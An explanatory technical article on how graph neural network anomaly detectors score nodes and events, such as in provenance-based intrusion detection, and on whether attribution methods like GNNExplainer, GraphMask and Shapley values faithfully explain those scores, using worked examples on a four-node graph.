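# Node-level explanations for graph neural network anomaly detectors and their faithfulness

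## How a graph neural network scores nodes as anomalous

Graph anomaly detection is the search for unusual items in a network. An item may be a bot among the accounts of a social network, a sudden large payment between two accounts that rarely deal with each other, or a server process that opens files it has never used before. Most recent detectors rely on a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. The detector uses these vectors to compute an anomaly score for a node, an edge, a time window or a whole graph, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

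An explanation of such an alert identifies the nodes, edges or past events that produced the score, and it is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the detector computed. It may establish what the detector flagged, what drove the score or what happened in the world without establishing the other two.

### Graphs, features and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node $i$ has a feature vector $x_i$, a list of numbers that describes it, such as an account's age and number of posts. A row $a_i$ records the node's edges, with a 1 for every node that $i$ has an edge to and a 0 for every other node.

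A four-node graph can illustrate most of what follows. Each node has one feature, with value 0 for A, 10 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D. B, C and D each have one edge, to A.

GNNs work by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the general form, in which each round has two steps:

$$m_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_t(h_i^t, h_j^t, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i^{t+1} = U_t(h_i^t, m_i^{t+1})$$

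Here $h_i^t$ is the vector of node $i$ after $t$ rounds, and $h_i^0$ is the node's features. The set $N(i)$ contains the node's neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ holds any features of the edge between $i$ and $j$. The function $M_t$ turns each neighbour's vector into a message, the sum adds up the messages, and $U_t$ combines the result with the node's previous vector. Training sets the parameters of both functions. Each round is one layer of the network. Many networks use a mean instead of a sum.

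Suppose a layer replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and the mean of its neighbours' values. After one round, A has 2, B has 5, C has 0 and D has 1. After the second, A has 2, B has 3.5, C has 1 and D has 1.5. C and its only neighbour, A, both began at 0, so C's value of 1 came from nodes two steps away, five sixths of it from B.

The four values have also moved closer together, from a range of 10 at the start to 2.5 after two rounds. This effect is called oversmoothing. *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2024), lists it among the main difficulties of the field because it can make an anomalous node look like its neighbours.

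The receptive field of a score is the part of the graph and its history that can influence the score. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines the receptive field of a node as the smallest set of nodes that suffices to reproduce the network's output for that node. In a network with $k$ layers, this set extends $k$ steps from the node. *AGL* (2020), which describes an industrial system for learning on graphs, states as a theorem that the neighbourhood within $k$ steps contains exactly the information a $k$-layer network needs. An explanation of the node's vector should therefore include nothing further away.

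Even with this limit, a node's receptive field can be large, because neighbourhoods grow fast. *Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) gives an upper bound of $(K^{L+1}-1)/(K-1)$ nodes for $L$ layers in a graph where no node has more than $K$ neighbours. With three layers, that is 1,111 nodes for ten neighbours and just over a million for a hundred. Some detectors have no such limit. *FoundAna* (Nakarmi, Dahal and colleagues, 2026) combines message passing with attention layers that compare every pair of nodes, so each node's receptive field is the whole graph.

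### Scores for nodes

One family of scores measures the mismatch between a node and its neighbourhood. The simplest is the absolute difference between a node's feature and the mean of its neighbours' features. In the four-node graph, the mean for A's neighbours is (10 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4. B, C and D each have A as their only neighbour, so the mean for each is A's feature, 0.

| Node | Feature | Neighbours' mean | Score | Alert at threshold 3 |
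|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |

The receptive field of A's score is the whole graph, while B's score depends on A and B alone.

Working detectors learn what a match looks like. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, train a network, CoLA, to judge whether a node and a small piece of graph belong together. For each node the method samples one piece by a random walk from the node itself and another by a random walk from some other node. It blanks out the features of the walk's starting node, since otherwise the network could simply recognise it. The network then gives each pairing an agreement between 0 and 1, written $s^{(+)}$ for the node's own surroundings and $s^{(-)}$ for the foreign ones, and the score is

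$$f(v_i) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(s_{i,r}^{(-)} - s_{i,r}^{(+)}\right)$$

over $R$ rounds of sampling. A normal node should score close to 0 − 1 = −1. For an anomalous node the network cannot tell the pairings apart, both agreements lie near 0.5, and the score rises towards 0. The repetition matters for a node with a few odd edges among many ordinary ones, because any single walk may miss the odd ones. It also means that the score is an average over random samples and may shift a little from run to run.

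Reconstruction error is a second family. An encoder compresses the graph into one short vector $z_i$ per node, and a decoder tries to rebuild the features and edges from these vectors. Normal nodes make up most of the training data, so the network should learn to rebuild them well and make larger errors on anomalies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Anomaly Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, found this design to be the most widely used at the time. DOMINANT, an early example, scores a node by

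$$\text{Score}(v_i) = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert a_i - \hat a_i\rVert_2 + \alpha\,\lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert_2$$

where the hats mark the rebuilt versions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between edges and features.

Two properties of this formula matter for explaining the score. First, the node's features are both the encoder's input and the target of the comparison, so changing a feature can change both the reconstruction and its target. Second, the row $a_i$ has an entry for every node $j$ in the graph, including those with no edge to $i$, and the decoder computes each entry from $z_i$ and $z_j$. The score can therefore depend on nodes well outside the receptive field of $z_i$.

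Supervised detectors treat the task as classification. They need a graph in which people have already marked some nodes as anomalous ($y_i = 1$) and others as normal ($y_i = 0$). The network turns each node's final vector into a probability $p_i$, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

After training, $p_i$ serves as the anomaly score. Such a detector can use what investigators know about past fraud. But labels are rare and expensive, and Qiao and colleagues note that knowledge of one kind of anomaly may not carry over to another.

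### Provenance graphs and the error in predicting an event

In computer security the graph usually comes from a system log. A provenance graph is a graph of a computer's activity in which the nodes are processes, files and network sockets, and the edges are timestamped events between them. Standard logging tools such as Windows ETW and Linux Audit supply the raw records. The four events below condense the opening of a simulated attack that Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Kairos*, use as their example, in which an intruder exploits a flaw in the Firefox browser:

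1. The process *firefox* writes the file */home/admin/clean*.
2. A new process, *clean*, executes that file.
3. The process *clean* receives data from a socket connected to the intruder's server.
4. The process *clean* writes the file *profile*.

This gives five nodes and four edges. Each edge points from the process that acts to the thing it acts on, so the third edge points from *clean* to the socket, even though the data went from the socket to *clean*. Each of the four event types is ordinary by itself. The full recording contains 32.4 million events, about 3,119 of which belong to the attack.

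KAIROS, the detector in that paper, trains only on benign activity and scores each event by how badly it predicts the event's type. For each new event, the network uses the two nodes and their surroundings to assign a probability to each of nine types, including read, write, execute, send and receive. The score is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the actual type, which equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the actual type. If it gave 0.9 to the write in the first event, because browsers often write files, the score is about 0.11. If it gave only 0.01 to the execution in the second, the score is about 4.6.

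KAIROS also keeps a state vector for each node, which starts at zero and changes with every event involving that node. It scores a new event using the states from just before that event, so the event's own type cannot leak into the prediction. The receptive field therefore extends back in time, and what a process did much earlier can still raise or lower the prediction error for its current events.

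In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) describe Velox, a detector that predicts an event's type using only the names and addresses of its two endpoints, without message passing. On their benchmarks, Velox detected attacks about as well as ORTHRUS, a GNN-based detector from the same research group, and needed much less computation.

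The receptive field of even a simple model like Velox needs checking against the code. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) found in *Where the Numbers Come From* that the released version of Velox reused a memory buffer, which leaked information about how many edges a node had into the input. An explanation that listed only the declared attributes would have missed this leak.

### From edge scores to alerts

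A detector that scores events must still decide which nodes to report. Velox and ORTHRUS give each node the largest error among its edges. FoundAna adds the errors up, with the score

$$s_i = \gamma_1 \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert_2 + \gamma_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left|A_{ij} - \hat A_{ij}\right|$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the edge exists, $\hat A_{ij}$ is its rebuilt value, and the two weights balance features against edges.

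The choice between the maximum and the sum can reverse a ranking. A node with a single edge of error 5 scores 5 either way, while a node with a hundred edges of error 0.1 each scores 0.1 by the maximum and 10 by the sum. Under the maximum, one event accounts for a node's entire score. That event's error also counts for both of its endpoints, so if the second event in the attack above has the largest error, the process *clean* and the file it executes receive the same score.

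Scores for larger units follow the same pattern. KAIROS divides time into windows of 15 minutes and averages the errors that lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean. It then multiplies the scores of windows that share suspicious nodes, and raises an alert if the product is too high. To score a whole graph, a network can pool all its node vectors into one and compute the score from that. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), which rebuilt eight provenance-based detectors in one framework, warns that the level at which a detector reports anomalies can substantially affect its measured results.

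The last step is to set the threshold for flagging a node. A common rule uses the highest score from a validation period of benign activity held back from training. Moon and colleagues point out that this rule fixes the false-alarm rate without anyone choosing it. If a benign test node and $N$ benign validation nodes are alike in distribution and have no tied scores, each of the $N+1$ nodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the test node raises a false alarm with probability $1/(N+1)$.

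With 999 validation nodes, that is one in a thousand. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) reports 68 malicious nodes among 268,153 in a benchmark recording from a host named CADETS, made during exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA. At that rate, the detector would produce about 268 false alarms, roughly four times the number of malicious nodes. When Moon and colleagues cut down the validation data for one trained model on CADETS, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, with no change to the model or its test scores.

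ORTHRUS sorts the nodes that score above the threshold into two clusters and reports only the more anomalous cluster. Whether it reports a node therefore depends on the other nodes' scores as well as the node's own.

These detectors are meant for fraud teams in banks, moderators of online platforms and analysts who monitor company networks. The security tools are still mostly research systems, and Bilot and Pasquier judged them far from ready for real-world use. All of these users have to investigate further once they have a score. A bank investigator needs to know which transactions, and which details of them, made an account suspicious, which Qiao and colleagues describe as hard to establish. Cheng and colleagues criticize ThreaTrace, an earlier detector, for reporting only nodes. In the Firefox attack it might point to the browser and to *clean*, but the analyst would still have to trace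 thousands of edges by hand. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), an evaluation of provenance-based detectors in industrial settings, found that fine-grained results do not fully match what an investigation requires, which makes investigations costly. In the four-node graph, the analyst would see that A scored 4 and B scored 10 but would not learn that A's own value is the same as C's.

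## What it means to pinpoint an anomalous node

In the four-node graph, the detector flags A but not C, although both have the value 0. B causes the difference. Without B, the mean of A's neighbours would be (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so A would score 1 and the detector would not flag it.

The claim that a detector has pinpointed node A can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that the detector gave A a high score, which the detector's output shows. It can mean that A drove a score, either its own or another node's. Testing this requires experimenting on the detector, for example by removing A and scoring the graph again. Or it can mean that A took part in a real fault or attack, which depends on facts outside the detector, such as what an intruder did.

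### Where the three claims come apart

A detector can flag one node because of another in real systems too. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. The detector predicts each device's next reading and flags the device whose actual reading is furthest from the prediction. In one attack, the testbed's operators spoofed the readings of a pressure sensor, DPIT301, to repeatedly trigger a backwash process, which pump P602 controls. The detector then predicted that a related pump, P601, would run well below its normal speed, and it flagged P601.

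Wang and colleagues' attribution method highlighted a path from DPIT301 through P602 to P601. The detector had flagged the wrong device, but the spoofed sensor had driven the score. This is a single case, and they interpreted the picture already knowing which sensor was spoofed, but it shows how an attribution could lead an operator from the flagged device to the one under attack.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) notes that one anomaly in a complex system typically causes a cascade of others, so detecting them all does not identify the root cause. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) similarly notes that, within a single record, a large error on one feature may stem from odd behaviour in another.

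In KAIROS, an event's error counts for both endpoints, so a file can come under suspicion because of the process that read it. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only rare nodes. They measure rareness as $\ln(N/(N_v+1))$, where $N$ is the number of time windows and $N_v$ is the number that contain the node. Over 100 windows, a node that appears in 99 scores 0, and a node that has never appeared scores about 4.6. The filter removes common files but does not test whether a node caused the error.

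A hijacked process is harder to classify. In the Firefox attack, the intruder came back a few days later, injected code into the mail program and used it to scan the network for other machines. The process kept its name and could have gone on handling mail. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) point out that a single label on such a process covers both its malicious and its ordinary actions. The mail process took part in the attack, but an ordinary event could still trigger an alert on it. A claim about the attack should therefore specify events and times as well as the node.

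Even the list of nodes that took part in an attack depends on how taking part is defined. The labels that Guerra and colleagues use come from tracing forward from the attack's root causes and backward from its final effects. A process on both traces counts as part of the attack. They call a process that is only on the forward trace "contaminated" and leave it out of the scoring, because the intruder may have affected it without using it. These labels can miss failed exploits and reconnaissance, which are not on the successful attack path.

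A detector can also flag the right process for a superficial reason, such as an unfamiliar name. Guerra and colleagues tested a simple allowlist, which flags any process whose executable name or path did not appear in the training data. At the chosen thresholds, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than that of every learned detector on all four of their main benchmark recordings. A correct alert on an attack process is therefore weak evidence that the detector responded to malicious behaviour, although this result does not prove that the learned detectors rely on names.

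Rare but harmless activity causes the opposite problem. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, which adds explanations to KAIROS, report that the detector flagged benign events in a window after an attack, such as a system maintenance process doing something atypical. They judged that the explanation correctly identified the unusual events behind the process's high score, even though the process had nothing to do with the attack. Such an explanation may help an analyst dismiss the alert, but it could also make a false alarm look justified.

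Some alerts do not identify a specific node. Unicorn, an earlier detector, condenses a whole provenance graph into one feature vector, so its alert applies to the whole graph. KAIROS raises alerts on groups of linked time windows, which can contain thousands of nodes and edges. To narrow an alert down, it keeps the high-error events and sorts them into densely connected communities. Cheng and colleagues report that for the Firefox attack this left 20 nodes out of about 690,000 and 29 edges out of 32.4 million. The result missed some of the attack's activity and included some activity that the official account does not mention.

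The events with the highest errors are not necessarily the ones that drove the alert. If the errors that count towards a window's score are 8, 5 and 5, the score is their mean, 6. Removing one of the events with error 5 would raise the score to 6.5 if the cut-off stays the same, so that event lowers the window's score even though it is anomalous by its own score.

A node can also matter because it links windows. KAIROS multiplies the scores of linked windows, so two windows that score 6 and 7 and share one suspicious node have a joint score of 42. Without the link, the highest score would be 7.

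### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, which for a detector means the computation behind the score. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

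Suppose a detector gives each node the largest error among its events, and *clean*, the malicious process in the Firefox attack, scores 4.6 because of the event in which it executed its file. An explanation that attributes this score to its connection with the intruder's server would be plausible, since any analyst would find that connection suspicious. But it would be unfaithful, because the connection came after the execution and so could not have affected the execution's error, and the connection's own error was smaller.

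The leak of edge counts that Moon and colleagues found in Velox illustrates the reverse case. If the leak raised a process's score, an explanation that identified it would be faithful, but few analysts would accept the leak as a reason to suspect the process.

People may even make better decisions with an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and perform better, although the highlights had no connection to the classifier's reasoning.

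For this reason, they argue that human judgement and human-provided labels should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the known steps of an attack tests its plausibility in this sense.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and so loses some information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions researchers draw from them can vary between tasks and models.

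### Necessity and sufficiency

The two basic ways to test whether a set of nodes $S$ drove a score are to remove $S$ and to keep only $S$. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) connects removal with counterfactual reasoning, used to find a necessary set, and keeping with factual reasoning, used to find a sufficient one.

Let $f(G)$ be the explained quantity, meaning the exact output that the explanation is about, such as A's score. Write $G \setminus S$ for the graph without $S$, and $G_S$ for the graph that keeps only $S$ and the node with the score in question. Then

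$$\text{necessity score}(S) = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency gap}(S) = \left|f(G) - f(G_S)\right|$$

A high necessity score means that the output falls a long way without $S$. A small sufficiency gap means that $S$ alone almost reproduces the output. For A's score of 4, some of the possible sets give these values:

| Set S | A's score without S | Necessity score | A's score with only S | Sufficiency gap |
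|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B and D | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C and D | 10 | −6 | 1 | 3 |

The pair B and D has the highest necessity score, but the pair B and C has the smallest sufficiency gap. A negative necessity score means the set was lowering A's score. Removing all three neighbours would leave no mean to compare A with, so the detector would need a rule for that case, and that rule would determine the necessity score.

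Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any one of them is sufficient for the label, but removing it does not change the label, so its necessity is zero. A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if an alert requires both a new file and a connection to an unknown server, removing either one ends the alert, but neither can produce it alone.

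Azzolin and colleagues also use a stricter idea of sufficiency. A prime implicant explanation is a minimal part of the graph that preserves the label no matter which other parts one adds back. They prove that an explanation is fully sufficient exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and that it has some necessity exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant. In the edge example, each edge is a prime implicant on its own, so only the set of all edges has any necessity.

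Keeping only $S$ is a weaker test because it checks one reduced graph and none of the graphs between that one and the full graph. Suppose a classifier labels a graph positive if it has no isolated nodes, and the full graph is a triangle. One edge and its two endpoints pass the test on their own, but adding back the third node without its edges changes the label.

### Fixing the explained quantity

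We can judge an explanation only after fixing the quantity it is meant to explain. B alone is a poor explanation of A's score by the sufficiency gap, because keeping only B gives a score of 10 instead of 4. But B completely explains the alert, because A stays above the threshold of 3 when B is present, whichever other neighbours remain, and never reaches it without B.

Many explainers fit a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that fades edges, nodes or features out of the input. One widely used method, *GNNExplainer* (2019), searches for the part of the graph that has the highest mutual information with the network's own prediction. In practice, it fits the mask so that the network assigns a high probability to a chosen label when given the masked graph. The choice of label can reverse the result for a detector such as KAIROS, whose score is the error in predicting an event's type.

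This works in the right direction for a supervised detector with the labels "normal" and "anomalous". A mask that raises the probability of "anomalous" also raises the anomaly score. In KAIROS, by contrast, the obvious label to choose is the event's actual type $y$. Let $p_y(G)$ be the probability that the detector gives to that type, and let $G \odot M$ be the graph after applying the mask $M$. Then

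$$s(G) = -\ln p_y(G)$$

$$\min_M \left[-\ln p_y(G \odot M)\right] = \min_M\, s(G \odot M)$$

The mask that best predicts the actual type therefore gives the lowest anomaly score, and it picks out whatever makes the event look normal.

The execution event in the Firefox attack has a probability of 0.01 and a score of about 4.6. If keeping one part of its surroundings raised the probability to 0.6 (a score of 0.5), and keeping another part left it at 0.012 (a score of 4.4), a mask fitted to the actual type would prefer the first part. The analyst needs the second part because it reproduces the error.

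A correct objective preserves the error:

$$\min_M \left[s(G \odot M) - s(G)\right]^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the masked score close to the original score, the second keeps the mask small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. One could also target necessity instead of sufficiency by looking for a small set whose removal lowers $s$ the most. Dhanuka and Rastogi include the label-fitting term in their published objective for one explainer, while another of their explainers preserves the original error.

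Reversing the sign and maximising the score would not solve the problem, because in the four-node graph it would select B alone and explain a score of 10 that A never had. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to GNNExplainer, which maximises the output probability regardless of its original value. An explanation of an uncertain alert could then show why the detector would have been nearly certain about a different graph.

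Another option is to explain the type the detector predicted. If the detector gave a probability of 0.95 to a read and the process executed a file instead, the execution had a probability of at most 0.05 and a score of at least 3. A mask that preserves the prediction of a read therefore also preserves a high error. This works less well when the detector spreads its probability over many types, because then there is no strong prediction to explain.

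Detectors that predict a number have a related problem. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, study models that predict an output $y$ from inputs $x$, such as a building's energy use from the temperature and humidity. They prove that three standard methods, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, explain the prediction $f(x)$ and ignore its deviation from the observed value. Applying the methods to $f(x) - y$ does not help, because the observed $y$ is a constant and

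$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left[f(x) - y\right] = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Two days with the same weather would receive the same attributions even if the building used a normal amount of energy on one day and twice as much on the other.

The proof covers the plain difference between prediction and observation, but not the score in KAIROS, where the actual type determines which probability enters the logarithm. In both cases, though, the explainer should work on the anomaly score itself. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) reaches this conclusion for reconstruction-based detectors, and *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) redesigns the Shapley calculation for anomaly scores.

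### Anomalous compared with what

A node's score also depends on what the node is compared with. A stands out from its neighbours, but A and C are equally far from the whole graph's mean of 3. An explanation of A's alert should therefore describe A as unusual for its neighbourhood, since its value is not unusual in the graph as a whole.

Attribution methods have their own baselines. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x^0$ to the actual input $x$. The shares sum to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, so changing the baseline changes both the shares and their total. Shapley values, in the version that Idé and Abe analyse, compare the output with its average over the data distribution.

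The choice of baseline can have a large effect when the input is a graph. Wang and colleagues tested integrated gradients on a classifier for Cora, a network of scientific papers joined by citations. They perturbed the edges and measured the mean squared difference between the change an explanation predicted and the actual change in the classifier's output. This error was 0.21 with an all-zero baseline and about 0.004 with a random one. They suggest that a graph with no edges is too far from any meaningful input to serve as a baseline.

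Another approach compares the anomaly with something normal and similar. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) runs integrated gradients between the anomaly and the nearest normal point. On two datasets, this gave lower attribution errors than SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) or LIME. The researchers measured error against labels they assigned themselves, because no standard set existed, so the result is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful. Idé and Abe instead look for a nearby input that would have made the observed output as likely as possible, and use its difference from the actual input as the attribution.

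The baseline can also determine which of two anomalies looks like the source. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, consider a quantity $X$ that influences $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and the noise $N$ are independent and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that $X$ is 2 and $N$ is 1, so $Y$ is 3. The standard deviation of $Y$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so $Y$ is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, slightly further out than $X$. A ranking by score would therefore identify $Y$ as the source. Given that $X$ is 2, however, $Y$ is only one standard deviation above its expected value, and noise at least that high occurs about 16% of the time. By this standard, nothing unusual happened at $Y$, and the anomaly came from $X$.

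This method requires knowing which quantities influence which, and it assumes that those relationships still hold during the anomaly. KAIROS also uses a conditional baseline, the history of an event's two nodes. But its predictions reflect patterns, so the history that made an event look unlikely may not have caused the event.

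## Attributing a score to nodes, edges and past events

An attribution divides the explained quantity among parts of the detector's input. Three common methods divide A's score of 4 among its neighbours as follows:

| Method | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Deleting one neighbour at a time | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 5.83 | −1.67 | −0.17 | 4 |

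All three identify B as the main contributor. They differ on whether D raised or lowered the score and whether C had any effect.

### Three ways to divide one score

The cheapest method multiplies each feature by the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes as that feature changes:

$$\phi_j = x_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

Near the actual input, A's score equals $(x_B + x_C + x_D)/3 - x_A$. Each neighbour therefore has a gradient of 1/3, and multiplying this by the neighbours' features of 10, 0 and 2 gives the first row of the table. The method needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all the inputs.

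These shares depend on where zero lies on the feature's scale. If we add 5 to all four features, the anomaly is the same and A's score is still 4, but C's share changes to 1.67. B and D now receive 5 and 2.33, and A itself receives −5.

The second method deletes one neighbour, rescores the graph and records how far the score falls, which is the necessity score of that neighbour alone. Without C, the mean of A's neighbours rises from 4 to 6, so C receives −2. In general, deleting neighbour $j$ from $n$ neighbours with mean $\bar x$ gives it $(x_j - \bar x)/(n-1)$. These values sum to zero, so they are separate effects, not shares of the 4. The method reruns the detector once for each neighbour.

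Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Suppose that A's neighbours join the graph one at a time. A neighbour's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all the orders in which they could join:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of neighbours and $v(S)$ is A's score when A has only the neighbours in $S$. In two of the six orders, B joins first and raises the score from 0 to 10. B adds 5 when it follows C alone, 4 when it follows D alone, and 3 in each of the two orders where it joins last. B's average contribution is (2 × 10 + 5 + 4 + 2 × 3)/6 = 5.83.

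Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the four axioms that Shapley values satisfy: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no players. The calculation above assumes that A scores 0 with no neighbours. If it scored 3, each of the three shares would be lower by 1. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of neighbours, which means 8 scores here but more than a million for 20 neighbours.

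### Masking a message and deleting an edge

Most of the disagreement about C comes from the divisor in the mean. Setting C's message to zero leaves the sum at 12 and the divisor at 3, so A's score does not change. Deleting the edge raises the score from 4 to 6 because C affects the score only through the divisor, which falls to 2.

If the divisor stays at 3, the score is a plain sum, and all three methods give 3.33, 0 and 0.67. If the divisor shrinks as an edge's weight falls, the gradients with respect to the three edge weights are 2, −1.33 and −0.67, which have the same signs as the deletion results. In this example, the signs for C and D depend on whether one masks messages or deletes edges, not on the attribution method.

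Deletion has a drawback in trained networks. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when a node has few. Deleting an edge can then change the output for reasons unrelated to what the edge carried. Their method, GraphMask, keeps the number of neighbours fixed and replaces a masked message $m$ with a learned baseline $b$:

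$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

where $z$ is 1 for a message that stays and 0 for one that goes. The baseline matters as much as the mask. In the four-node graph, masking neighbour $j$ lowers A's score by $(x_j - b)/3$, so C receives 0 with a baseline of 0 and −1.33 with a baseline of 4.

In a system log, deleting an edge represents an event that never happened, while masking its message represents one that happened but gave the detector no information. An analyst who wants to know whether the alert would have occurred without a certain event needs deletion, even though it may give the detector a graph unlike those it was trained on.

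### Learned masks

Methods that test one edge at a time can miss edges that matter only together. *GNNExplainer* instead adjusts the weights of all edges in the receptive field at once. It works as follows:

1. Give every edge an adjustable number, and use a sigmoid function to turn it into a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Run the detector on the graph with these weights.
3. Compute a loss that combines the fit to the explained quantity with penalties for large masks and for weights far from both 0 and 1.
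4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent and repeat.
5. Discard the edges with low weights.

For $T$ rounds and $|E|$ edges the cost is of order $T|E|$, and the next alert needs a new mask from the beginning.

GNNExplainer applies a second mask to the features. It replaces a masked feature with a value drawn at random from the data, because setting it to zero would hide cases where zero is itself informative. C, whose feature is 0, is such a case. The mean feature in the four-node graph is 3, so replacing C's value with a random draw raises A's score to 5 on average, and C receives an attribution of −1 instead of 0.

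The weights in a mask depend partly on the explainer's settings, so they are not shares of the score. Suppose we mask messages while keeping the divisor fixed and use the error-preserving objective from the previous section, $(s - 4)^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best mask gives B a weight of 1, D a weight of 0.89 and C a weight of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, D's weight also drops to 0, even though the detector and the graph are the same.

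If the divisor changes with the mask, the weights are even less informative. Setting all three weights to 1 or all three to 0.1 reproduces the score of 4, and the size penalty favours 0.1.

### Masks from a shared network

Fitting a mask to a single score also creates a subtler problem, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. In a task they built, coloured edges join a central node to 6 to 12 neighbours, and a network predicts whether edges of one named colour outnumber those of another. Their trained network was always right, which requires counting every edge of both colours.

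GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of these edges, although all the edges it chose were relevant. When the first colour was in the majority, it kept a single edge of that colour, because one edge against none is still a majority and gives the same answer. When the first colour was not in the majority, getting the same answer required no edges.

The single edge is a sufficient explanation as defined in the previous section, but it poorly describes a computation that counted all the edges. Similarly, an explanation for a detector that compares failed logins with successful ones could show only one failed login when there were fifty.

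GraphMask reduces this bias by training one small network to decide which messages to keep in every graph. For each message, this network uses only information available at the same layer of the detector, so it does not know the final answer. Training minimises the number of messages kept, under the constraint that the output changes by no more than a tolerance $\beta$:

$$\max_{\lambda}\min_{\pi,b} \sum_{\text{graphs}} \left[\text{messages kept} + \lambda\left(D[f(G)\,\Vert\,f(G_S)] - \beta\right)\right]$$

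Here $\pi$ stands for the small network's parameters, $G_S$ for the graph with its masked messages replaced, and $D$ for the difference between the two outputs. On the colour task, GraphMask found all the relevant edges with a precision of 98.8%. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted its masks to each example separately, it found only 26.2% of them, so the better result came from sharing the small network across examples.

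A similar pattern appeared in a three-layer question-answering network. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of total importance to the bottom layer, but removing that layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Just over half of the messages GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer.

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced at about the same time, also shares one network across explanations. To explain the output for node $v$, it takes the detector's final vectors for $v$ and for the two ends of each edge and computes

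$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v]), \qquad \hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where MLP is a small neural network, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At a low temperature $\tau$, the weight $\hat e_{ij}$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The formula thus imitates a coin toss about keeping the edge, but it still has a gradient that training can use.

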